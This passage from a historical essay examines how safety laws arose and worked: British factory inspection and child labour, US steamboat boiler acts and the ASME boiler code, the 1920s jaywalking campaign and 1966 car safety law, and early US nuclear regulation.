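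The Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 consolidated the earlier factory laws and covered almost all manufacturing. It banned the employment of children under ten and limited those aged ten to fourteen to half days. The inspectorate also got its first chief inspector, Alexander Redgrave, after a royal commission had criticised the old system of independent inspectors. Martin counts eight sub-inspectors in 1833 and 55 in 1878, and says there were never enough.

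### Did the law protect anyone?

By 1878 the inspectorate had powers and staff, and it was still operating three decades after the campaign that led to it had ended. It is harder to establish whether the hazard fell.

The inspectors were active, bringing 868 cases against 397 employers in 1838, in an industry with only a few thousand mills. But many of the magistrates were manufacturers, and they often acquitted on technicalities or imposed trivial fines. A table in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* records that in September 1862 Mary Jones of Bridgend paid a £1 penalty and £1 costs for employing three young people after six in the evening. Her penalty was half the lowest fine under the ineffective Act of 1802, which had been £2.

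Some mill owners also continued to evade the law. In 1850 Horner and a colleague visited a mill at Earby, where they saw one of the owners running towards the building but found nothing wrong. An anonymous letter then told them where to look, and on a second visit a constable found thirteen children hidden in the privies. Bartrip (*Success or failure*, 1985) and Peacock (*Factory Act Prosecutions*, 1985) debated how well prosecution worked, and historians still disagree about how fairly the magistrates applied the law.

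The accident returns are even less help. They began with the 1844 Act, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. Employers reported their own accidents, and Parliament kept changing which injuries counted and which trades had to report them. The inspectors' figure of 35 deaths in three years means that shafts were still killing about one worker a month a decade after the fencing clause, but we cannot tell from it whether the toll had been higher before.

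The best figures are for child employment. According to the inspectors' returns, the number of children under thirteen in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 percent. Enforcement started after the 1835 count, so the fall came when we would expect if the law caused it. But the law also gave owners a reason to hide child workers, so the returns may overstate the fall.

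In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) tested another official source, the 1851 census, against the age certificates and school registers of two cotton firms. They found that the census had missed about a third of the children in those records. After correcting the cotton figures, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851, more than the inspectors had counted in 1835. They conclude that the sharp fall after the 1833 Act did not happen.

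That goes a little too far, because the census recorded people's occupations but not where they worked. It would have included children who did textile work at home, whom the inspectors never counted. The firms' own records are better evidence. At the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 percent in 1844. These were large, well-run mills and may not be typical, but the law clearly did not remove children from them quickly.

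Factory law did shorten children's working hours. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, every half-timer in 1851 earned 1 shilling and 3 pence a week, exactly half the starting wage for full-time work. An owner secretly working them all day would probably have had to pay them more. The mill also kept registers of their schooling. Shorter hours meant less time near unguarded machines, so the risk to each child may have fallen even where the number of children employed did not.

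### Two sceptical readings

Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, argued that child labour in textiles was already declining before 1833. Two surveys offer some support for this. In 143 water-powered mills surveyed in 1788, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. In 982 mills surveyed by 1835, only 43 percent of workers were under eighteen. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165* (2023), Nardinelli attributes the long-term decline to better machines, which needed fewer children, and to rising incomes, which meant fewer families had to send their children to work.

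Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questions whether his economic model suits the early industrial economy. You and Tertzakian's evidence challenges it more directly. Quarry Bank had up-to-date machines and no longer used children in its most advanced spinning rooms, but it employed them in winding and carding instead. This evidence is a problem for both sides, since neither new machines nor the early Acts seem to have quickly reduced the number of children employed. Cunningham (2003), in *The decline of child labour*, surveyed Europe and North America and thought that studies of particular places might, at best, give some insight into the causes.

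Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 Act because it hurt their competitors more. Water-powered mills did rely more on children. Nardinelli estimated from the inspectors' data that children were at least 21 percent of their workers, against 14 percent or less in steam mills. Marvel's argument would also explain why some manufacturers suggested inspectors, since owners who obeyed the law would want their rivals to obey it too.

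The text of the Act complicates this, because it let water-powered mills work three extra hours a week to make up time lost to drought or flood, which their steam-powered rivals would not have wanted. Martin also finds that most manufacturers were hostile or ambivalent in 1833. Firm size may have mattered more than steam power because, according to You and Tertzakian, large firms could best afford the schools and relays that the law made necessary. Marvel may well be right that some employers gained, and their support may have made the law easier to pass, but a law that helps large firms can still limit a child's workday to six and a half hours.

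The Acts probably shortened children's hours in the mills that inspectors could reach and had a smaller, slower effect on how many children worked there. Their effect on injuries is unknown.

### The line to the Health and Safety Executive

Inspection spread beyond factories. Cawood counts ten national inspectorates set up in the fifty years after 1832, including those for mines, prisons, gunpowder stores and salmon fisheries. The factory inspectors kept their separate identity until the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. They then became part of the Health and Safety Executive, which began work on 1 January 1975 and still regulates safety at work in Britain.

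Hansard (1994) gives the equivalent of 742.5 full-time factory inspectors in 1979, 592.5 in 1988 and 702.5 in 1994. Deaths at work fell from 2.9 per 100,000 workers in 1974 to 0.4 in 2012–13. Esbester says this comparison allows for economic and occupational change. Some of that fall probably came from safer equipment that firms would have bought anyway.

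## Steam boiler explosions in the United States: a weak law, a strong law and an engineering code

The United States Congress passed its first safety law, on steamboat boilers, five years after Britain appointed its first factory inspectors. The law achieved little, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stronger one. Both laws dealt with the same hazard on the same rivers, so comparing them helps to show which parts of a safety law matter.

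### Why boilers burst

A steamboat boiler was a long iron drum partly filled with water. Hot gases from the fire passed through it in wide tubes called flues, which had to stay covered with water because bare iron soon got hot enough to weaken. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives the typical depth of water above the flues as only an inch on a steamboat, compared with about fourteen inches in a locomotive. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires going to save time. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes to this the fact that most explosions happened at or near docks.

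Boiler makers also used thin plates and sometimes poor iron. Engineers held down safety valves to get extra power in strong currents, where a boat without enough steam could hit the rocks. Many engineers had trained for only a few months. Thomas Haldeman, an experienced captain, wrote in 1830 that hardly one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve.

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848. He thought the public and legislators reacted less to the total than to the shock of individual disasters, which often happened in full view of a town. In February 1830, for example, the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people, many of them by scalding. But passengers bored by a long trip still urged captains to race.

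### The Franklin Institute experiments

After the Memphis explosion, Congress asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, had started its own inquiry but couldn't afford experiments, so he offered to pay for them, at an estimated cost of about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes this as the first federal money for private research.

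Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that cold water pumped into a very hot boiler turned instantly into high-pressure steam. Alexander Dallas Bache's team disproved the hydrogen theory. When they injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. They also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure slowly, though western boatmen believed that only a sudden surge could burst one. A second team, under Walter Johnson, measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

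These results made the hazard much less mysterious. If a boiler can burst simply because the steam pressure exceeds the strength of the metal, an inspector can test for the danger in advance. The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and staff, and penalties.

Congress therefore had good technical advice before it passed the weak law of 1838. Most of the people who ran the boats did not have that advice, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of a new study that included long extracts from the report.

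### Two laws on the same hazard

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House held it up. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while Invention & Technology's figures imply more than 180. The House then passed the bill, which became law in July as the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Congress replaced most of the act's system for passenger steamers in August 1852.

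| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Choice of inspectors** | District judge, when an owner applied | Customs collector, supervising inspector and judge, with Treasury approval |
| **Inspectors' pay** | $5 from the owner for each inspection | Annual salary, with a ban on other fees |
| **Boiler test** | "Thorough examination", with no method or standard | Yearly water-pressure test |
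| **Engineers** | Owner had to hire "skilful" ones | Yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke |
| **Vessels covered** | Passenger and freight | Passenger only, excluding ferries |

Under the first law, inspectors got their income from the owners whose boats they inspected. Bernhardt reports that some inspectors collected the fee without going near the boat. The law relied mainly on punishment after an accident. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, and crew members whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour. But owners often had too little money to be worth suing. The Waterways Journal counts only 18 manslaughter prosecutions in ten years and nine convictions, which mostly led to fines.

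The 1852 Act created nine supervising inspectors, who had to be experts in steam navigation and met at least once a year to set rules. Local inspectors could board boats between annual inspections, order repairs and summon witnesses. They tested each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. A standard new boiler had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch and was tested at 165.

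The Act also required a reliable supply of water to the boiler even when the boat was not moving. A separately driven pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", could provide this and was already becoming common. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, but the money went to the Treasury.

### What happened to the death rate

In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated industry that was failing until public outcry and scientific experts brought about better federal laws. Langlois and colleagues tested the first part of this account by estimating explosions and deaths per person-mile (one person travelling one mile) on the western rivers, where most explosions happened. Multiplying their yearly rates by their mileage estimates gives these totals:

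| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths increased after 1838 because traffic grew, but travel was getting safer well before the strong law. The explosion rate in 1839, the year after the 1838 Act, was less than half that of 1838, and it never returned to its old level. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the Act once they allowed for the long-term trend, though they don't print that calculation. Given how the inspections worked, better boilers and more experienced crews are a likelier explanation for the drop than the Act.

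The evidence for the 1852 Act, which took effect on the western rivers in January 1853, is stronger. Langlois and colleagues estimate in their main model that the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower under the law, after allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding. When they tested false start dates of 1848 and 1850, they found no significant effect.

They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the law. The actual rate was 77 percent below this projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860. Over eight years, the difference totals about 84 explosions. The shrinking gap suggests that part of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway.

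These estimates are rough because the mileage figures are reconstructions and the study is a first draft with at least one error. Its test of whether the pattern changed after 1852 gives a value of 5.31, but the inputs give about 3.9, which still exceeds the threshold of 2.71. Popular figures are less reliable. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act. Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number may include deaths from fires and collisions.

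Explosions were only part of the danger on steamboats. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, 80 of them from explosions, before adding a late disaster at Baton Rouge. The yearly series ends in 1860, so it excludes the *Sultana*, whose boilers exploded near Memphis in 1865, killing more than a thousand people.

The law's best-known number, its pressure limit for a standard boiler, probably had little effect. Bernhardt finds that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold pressures to 170 pounds, far above that limit, and that engineers usually ran at 175 to 200. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the water-pressure tests, which is plausible, though their data can't separate the effect of the tests from that of licensing or better pumps.

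Boilers also had to carry a metal alloy that melted when they got too hot, a requirement that came fairly directly from the Franklin Institute's research. The Treasury promoted one device based on this idea, the Evans safety guard, and had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers complained that it went off at too low a temperature, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but their statistics don't test this. Much of the improvement also came before 1849, when few people on the rivers knew about the research.

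### Who wanted the stronger law

Newspapers attacked Congress for its delay and printed angry letters, but Bernhardt finds that letters attributed to the "citizens of" a western city usually came from steamboat owners, merchants or engineers' associations.

Skilled engineers wanted reform for their own reasons. Owners were replacing them with cheaper men with little training, and the public blamed the whole profession for the explosions that followed. The engineers also resented the 1838 Act's presumption of negligence. Their associations lobbied for examinations and licences, and some members became inspectors under the new law. Like the Luddites, they were defending skilled work against cheaper labour, but keeping out untrained workers also protected passengers.

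Western owners wanted a better inspection system too, while east coast owners tended to oppose legislation. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The case does not quite fit Wilson's account of safety politics, because part of the industry expected to gain.

Public anger made Congress act, and without the *Moselle* there might have been no law in 1838. But the anger had much less influence on what the laws contained. The outcry of 1838 led to a weak law even though the Institute's advice was available. By 1852 an organised profession had also spent years working out what was wrong with that law.

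The Steamboat Inspection Service outlasted the steamboat era, and the U.S. Coast Guard now does its work.

### Boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not protect people who worked beside boilers in factories and sawmills. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other type of business.

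These figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began business in Connecticut in 1866. An insurer that has to pay for a burst boiler has a good reason to inspect it first and to refuse cover if the owner won't repair it. The American nuclear industry later used insurance in a similar way. Engineers in Britain were pursuing the same idea. In August 1866, Marten's *On Steam Boiler Explosions and Their Records* presented inspection to fellow engineers as a way to prevent explosions.

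Insurers developed this system without waiting for a public outcry or a law, but an owner with a bad boiler could go without insurance. National totals like Hartford's can't show whether insured boilers burst less often than uninsured ones.

### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 an old reserve boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer distrusted the boiler and used it reluctantly. The blast brought down the four-storey wooden building, where workers had oiled the floors to keep down dust, and gas from broken lines fed the fire that followed. Fifty-eight people died and 150 were injured.

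The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which promotes uniform boiler rules, published two accounts of the disaster in its *Bulletin* in 2005. One says that the boiler overheated, and the other says that it burst at its seams because of age and poor engineering. The difference matters because careful operation can prevent overheating, but preventing badly designed seams requires rules about how manufacturers build boilers.

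After working with inspectors and manufacturers for two years, Massachusetts legislators created a state Board of Boiler Rules. This was a stronger response than Congress's in 1838, probably because the legislators could draw on decades of experience with inspection.

Boiler makers who sold across the country now faced the possibility of different rules in each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, wrote a national code for the construction and working pressures of stationary boilers. It issued the code in 1915 as the 1914 edition, despite opposition from some manufacturers and railway managers.

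ASME could not enforce its code, but a state could pass a law requiring new boilers to meet it. South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005, for example, requires new boilers to follow the ASME code or another nationally recognised one, and lets the state order the shutdown of a boiler made unsafe by faulty installation or repair. Owners must file proof of regular inspection, which can be an insurance certificate showing that the boiler passed. Insurance companies do much of the checking. They can employ the inspectors, who must meet the National Board's examination standard or hold an equivalent qualification, and who receive no pay from the state.

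Engineers would probably have written a national code without the Brockton explosion, since they and the insurers had been working on the problem for decades. Public anger mattered more in getting Massachusetts to make rules compulsory, including for owners whom insurers could not reach. The number of lives the code saved is hard to estimate, because factories were also replacing their own steam engines with electric motors.

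The code took a long time to become compulsory everywhere. South Carolina was the last state without a boiler law, and 19 bills had failed there over thirty years, mainly because businesses that used the equipment opposed them. The sponsors of the twentieth bill left out pressure vessels (tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure), which users had been especially reluctant to see regulated. The bill had already passed the state senate when a boiler explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, an operator, on 30 March 2005. His family lobbied for the bill, and in May the governor, who had promised voters he would resist excessive regulation, let it become law without his signature.

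## Motor cars in the United States: a failed revolt in the 1920s and a safety agency in 1966

Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. The historian Peter Norton gives this estimate in *Street Rivals* (2007) and reports that about three-quarters of the people killed in cities were pedestrians. These deaths caused widespread anger, but pedestrians ended the decade with fewer rights than they had at the start. In the 1960s a second backlash, aimed mainly at car manufacturers, led to a federal safety agency.

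### The fight over the street

Most city people in 1920 thought of the street as a public space where anyone could walk and children could play, and courts largely agreed. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who said in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all". State speed limits for cities were typically around ten miles an hour in 1906, and Indiana's was still ten in 1919. Police could hardly enforce limits this low, and obeying them would have removed the car's main advantage over a horse.

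Local safety councils held "safety weeks" with parades in which floats portrayed cars as demons. Posters showed mothers holding the limp bodies of their children, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets.

Some people wanted cars to be fitted with a governor, a mechanical device that would keep them from exceeding the speed limit. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. Cars were killing more than 100 people a year in Cincinnati, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. In 1923, 42,000 residents signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Motoring businesses paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it that November by seven to one.

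Many of the 42,000 people who signed the petition can't have voted for the law. If they all had, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 294,000 votes against it, in a city of about 400,000 people including children. The campaign may have changed their minds, or signing may have been an easy way to express anger about the deaths. Some historians think Americans simply preferred cars. Scott Bottles, for example, argued that the public in Los Angeles chose them over mass transport. The Cincinnati vote is compatible with this view, but the industry's next steps suggest that it did not expect to keep winning such votes without changing public opinion.

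### How pedestrians got the blame

Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 that publicity about casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. After the Cincinnati vote, manufacturers, dealers and motor clubs across the country took up his approach.

They used the word "jaywalker" heavily. A "jay" was an ignorant country person, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians they were jaywalking, and a San Francisco safety campaign put pedestrians through mock trials in the street. In a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

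Newspapers had usually blamed drivers for accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, therefore set up an accident news service. Reporters filled in its forms, and the chamber sent back statistics with its own conclusions about who was at fault. Before the first forms arrived, George Graham, who had proposed the service, announced that pedestrians were to blame for most accidents.

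By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected the car industry's influence. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles that used the word in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. The word was still rare, but Norton thinks its spread reflects a much larger number of articles that blamed pedestrians without using it.

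In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to write a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. The code required pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it promoted the rules on every radio station. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that onlookers would laugh at the offenders and judges would have fewer chances to rule against the code. The code became a model for cities across the country.

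*Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) calls this change the "social reconstruction" of the street. Pedestrians had no organisation that could match the industry's. Some tried to popularise the insult "jay driver", but it didn't catch on. The new codes may have prevented some deaths, since a person who waits for a signal is less likely to be hit. But they put new duties on the people cars were killing and required nothing of carmakers.

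### The second collision

For decades afterwards, most safety campaigns focused on careless behaviour. If carelessness causes accidents, the obvious remedies are education and policing, and car design seems to matter little.

Researchers who studied crash injuries distinguished a car's collision with an object from a "second collision" a fraction of a second later, when the people inside, still moving at the car's original speed, hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Engineers can make this second collision less harmful even if they can't prevent the first. For instance, a seat belt holds the body back, and a steering column that collapses on impact slows the driver's chest over a longer distance.

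In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He found that survival depended greatly on how the body absorbed the force. He later led research on crash injuries at Cornell University. This work made it less important to decide who had caused an accident, because a padded dashboard protects drivers whether or not they were at fault.

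### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 Act

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought these ideas to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). The book attacked General Motors over the safety of its Chevrolet Corvair. According to ABC 17 News, it also criticised the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee.

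The scandal was a focusing event, although nobody had been hurt in it. It made a manufacturer look like the culprit in a debate that had long been about drivers. But senators had begun hearings on car safety in 1965, and President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress a traffic safety bill before General Motors admitted to the investigation. Some kind of law was therefore likely even without the scandal, but it probably made it harder for the industry to weaken the bill.

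Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, link the Act's ambition to the social reforms of the period and to excitement about the space race. The Act allowed a new federal agency to set safety standards for every new vehicle, including standards that would force manufacturers to develop new technology. Standards had to be practicable and objective and meet a need for safety, but cost was secondary. The legislation initially created two agencies, whose work passed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

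Congress told the agency to base its first rules on existing standards and issue them by the end of January 1967, and the government had already written safety requirements for the cars it bought. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns among the features that became compulsory in the 1960s.

Nader closely fits Wilson's description of a political entrepreneur, and his demand was easier for voters to accept than Cincinnati's had been. A speed governor would have slowed every motorist in the city, while the first federal standards changed how companies built cars and let people drive as before.

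### How many lives the standards saved

In 1966, about 5.5 people died in traffic crashes for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled. In 2025 the rate was 1.10, with 36,640 deaths, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). NHTSA estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that the rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, the second-lowest half-year rate on record.

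The 1966 Act does not account for the whole fall of about 80 percent. The rate had been falling for decades before the Act, and roads and emergency medicine also improved. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* estimates that improvements to the average vehicle on the road lowered its occupants' risk of death by 56 percent between the late 1950s and 2012. Vehicle design therefore explains much of the fall, but other changes must have contributed.

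The agency's most detailed estimate comes from *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). The study found that safety technologies covered by federal standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all the lives saved.

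Even the smaller figure depends on what manufacturers would have done without the rules. Mashaw and Harfst argue that since about 2000 the agency has mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planned to install. For example, about 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks already had electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, when the agency issued its rule in 2007. Yet Simons and colleagues attribute about 69 percent of the lives saved in recent years to the standards, which seems high if Mashaw and Harfst are right.

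The benefits also took a long time to arrive. By the yearly estimates, fewer than 3 percent of the lives credited to the standards had been saved by the end of 1983. Old cars stayed on the road for years, and fewer than 15 percent of people were wearing seat belts in 1983. New York became the first state to require belt use in 1984, most other states followed, and by 2007 more than 80 percent of people were wearing them. Much of the effect of the federal rules that put belts in cars depended on these later state laws.

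### Do safer cars make drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would cancel out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. If a crash is less likely to hurt you, you may drive faster. The driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, but they are exposed to the extra speed.

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with more risk-taking after the standards took effect. In a related paper quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he wrote that his most confident finding was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He thought extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

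In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited other studies showing that belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. But this doesn't fully answer Peltzman, because a device that protects people in a crash can also make crashes more common. The agency's estimates for belts and airbags have the same problem, because they rely on how well the devices protect people in a crash.

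Later estimates of the size of the effect differed. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the standards had reduced deaths, with little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but a much larger protective effect from the devices. In contrast, *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) reported an important but imprecisely estimated offset.

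These disagreements are unsurprising, because national death rates also depend on income, alcohol use and the age of drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Of the later tests, this one supports Peltzman most strongly, but it covers different equipment from the 1960s standards. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may drive faster because of them, but few would speed up because of a steering column that only collapses in a crash. Peltzman was probably right that some drivers take more risks in safer cars, but it seems unlikely that this cancelled out the entire benefit of the standards he studied.

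### The car that would not start

The agency soon faced a backlash against one of its own rules. Seat belts were now in every new car, but most people didn't wear them. Manufacturers were resisting a requirement for airbags or other automatic protection, so the agency accepted a temporary alternative called an ignition interlock. In most 1974 models, the engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting.

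Drivers were furious about the interlocks, and many disconnected them. In October 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring them and limited compulsory warning buzzers to eight seconds.

The interlock targeted a real hazard, unworn seat belts. But like Cincinnati's speed governor, it would have controlled motorists on every trip, and the public rejected both. Later state belt laws had the same purpose, but drivers could disobey them. People had also had another decade to get used to the idea, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

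### From standards to recalls

The courts, as well as angry drivers, weakened the agency. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before it took effect, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases decided between 1968 and 1978, including cases over its rules on automatic crash protection and antilock brakes. Judges wanted evidence from real use that a technology was practicable. But few cars had the technologies the agency was trying to require, and manufacturers did not have to try them while a rule was being challenged.

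Courts were much more willing to accept recalls, in which the agency makes a manufacturer deal with a defect that has already appeared. Congress had included this power in the 1966 Act almost as an afterthought. The 1974 law that banned the interlock requirement also made manufacturers repair safety defects for free. Mashaw and Harfst report that recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new standard for cars took effect between 1974 and 1986. They conclude that the agency adapted to survive by doing what judges and politicians would accept.

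Recalls are popular, but they address a small part of the problem. A federal survey published in 2008 attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those to poor maintenance. Mashaw and Harfst see no solid evidence that the safety benefits of mass recalls come close to their cost. However, they cite modeling by Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva that suggests recalling a car model reduces its accidents by about ten percent.

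The legal scholar Cary Coglianese told Congress in 2013 that a close look at the data did not support the claim that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged. The dispute is partly about what to measure, because a count of rules can stay high while the rules become less demanding. Mashaw and Harfst's main complaint is that newer rules mostly follow what the industry is already doing. The agency's finding about 1974 to 1986 also supports their account of the early years.

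### The people outside the car

The 1966 law did little for pedestrians, who had lost the argument in the 1920s. Saylor (2022) shows in *The Road to Transportation Justice* that by the mid-1970s the agency's researchers had identified the danger that vehicle designs posed to pedestrians. The agency repeatedly tried to write rules to address it, then postponed or abandoned them. Saylor blames a view of car safety as consumer protection, meant to protect the buyer. The agency's trouble in court may also have contributed.

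Witnesses at a Senate hearing in 2003 said that rollovers of SUVs and pickup trucks killed about 2,000 people a year, and that collisions between these vehicles and smaller cars killed about as many. Rollovers mainly threatened the people who had bought the trucks, and within about two years Congress ordered a rule to prevent rollovers, which led to the requirement for stability control. The collisions mainly killed people in the smaller car, and the agency let manufacturers deal with them through voluntary standards. A later government evaluation found that light trucks as a group improved by an average of 8 percent, but pickups did 5 percent worse.

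Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in the decade to 2019, when they passed 6,500. By then most new vehicles were SUVs and pickups, whose tall, blunt fronts make them especially dangerous to pedestrians. TRIP counts 6,529 pedestrian deaths in 2025.

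## Nuclear power in the United States: a new regulator and an industry that polices itself

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated the first American nuclear power plants. Unlike the federal agency that wrote car safety standards, it also had to promote the technology it regulated. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from radiation. These duties created a promoter-regulator conflict. Public opposition helped end this conflict in 1974, when Congress gave the safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five years later, an accident at Three Mile Island frightened the industry into inspecting itself.

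### One agency with two jobs

In 1954, Congress was in a hurry to develop civilian nuclear power, largely because American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead. The AEC therefore tried to protect the public without slowing the industry down, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker 2000). Walker was the historian of the NRC, the AEC's successor. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill nuclear power at birth.

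The conflict soon affected a permit decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway. Its two-step system let a company start building while safety questions were still open, because the company needed a second licence to operate. The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

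The first widespread objections to nuclear plants followed a public debate about fallout from weapons tests. In 1963 and 1964, local protests helped stop one plant in the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

Utilities then increased their reactor orders from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Many of the new reactors had a capacity of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the industry had operated none larger than about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent.

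### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its core is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. Engineers had assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactivity even if that system failed. In 1966 the advisory committee persuaded the AEC to set up a task force on the problem. A year later the task force concluded that containment might not hold, which meant that safety depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

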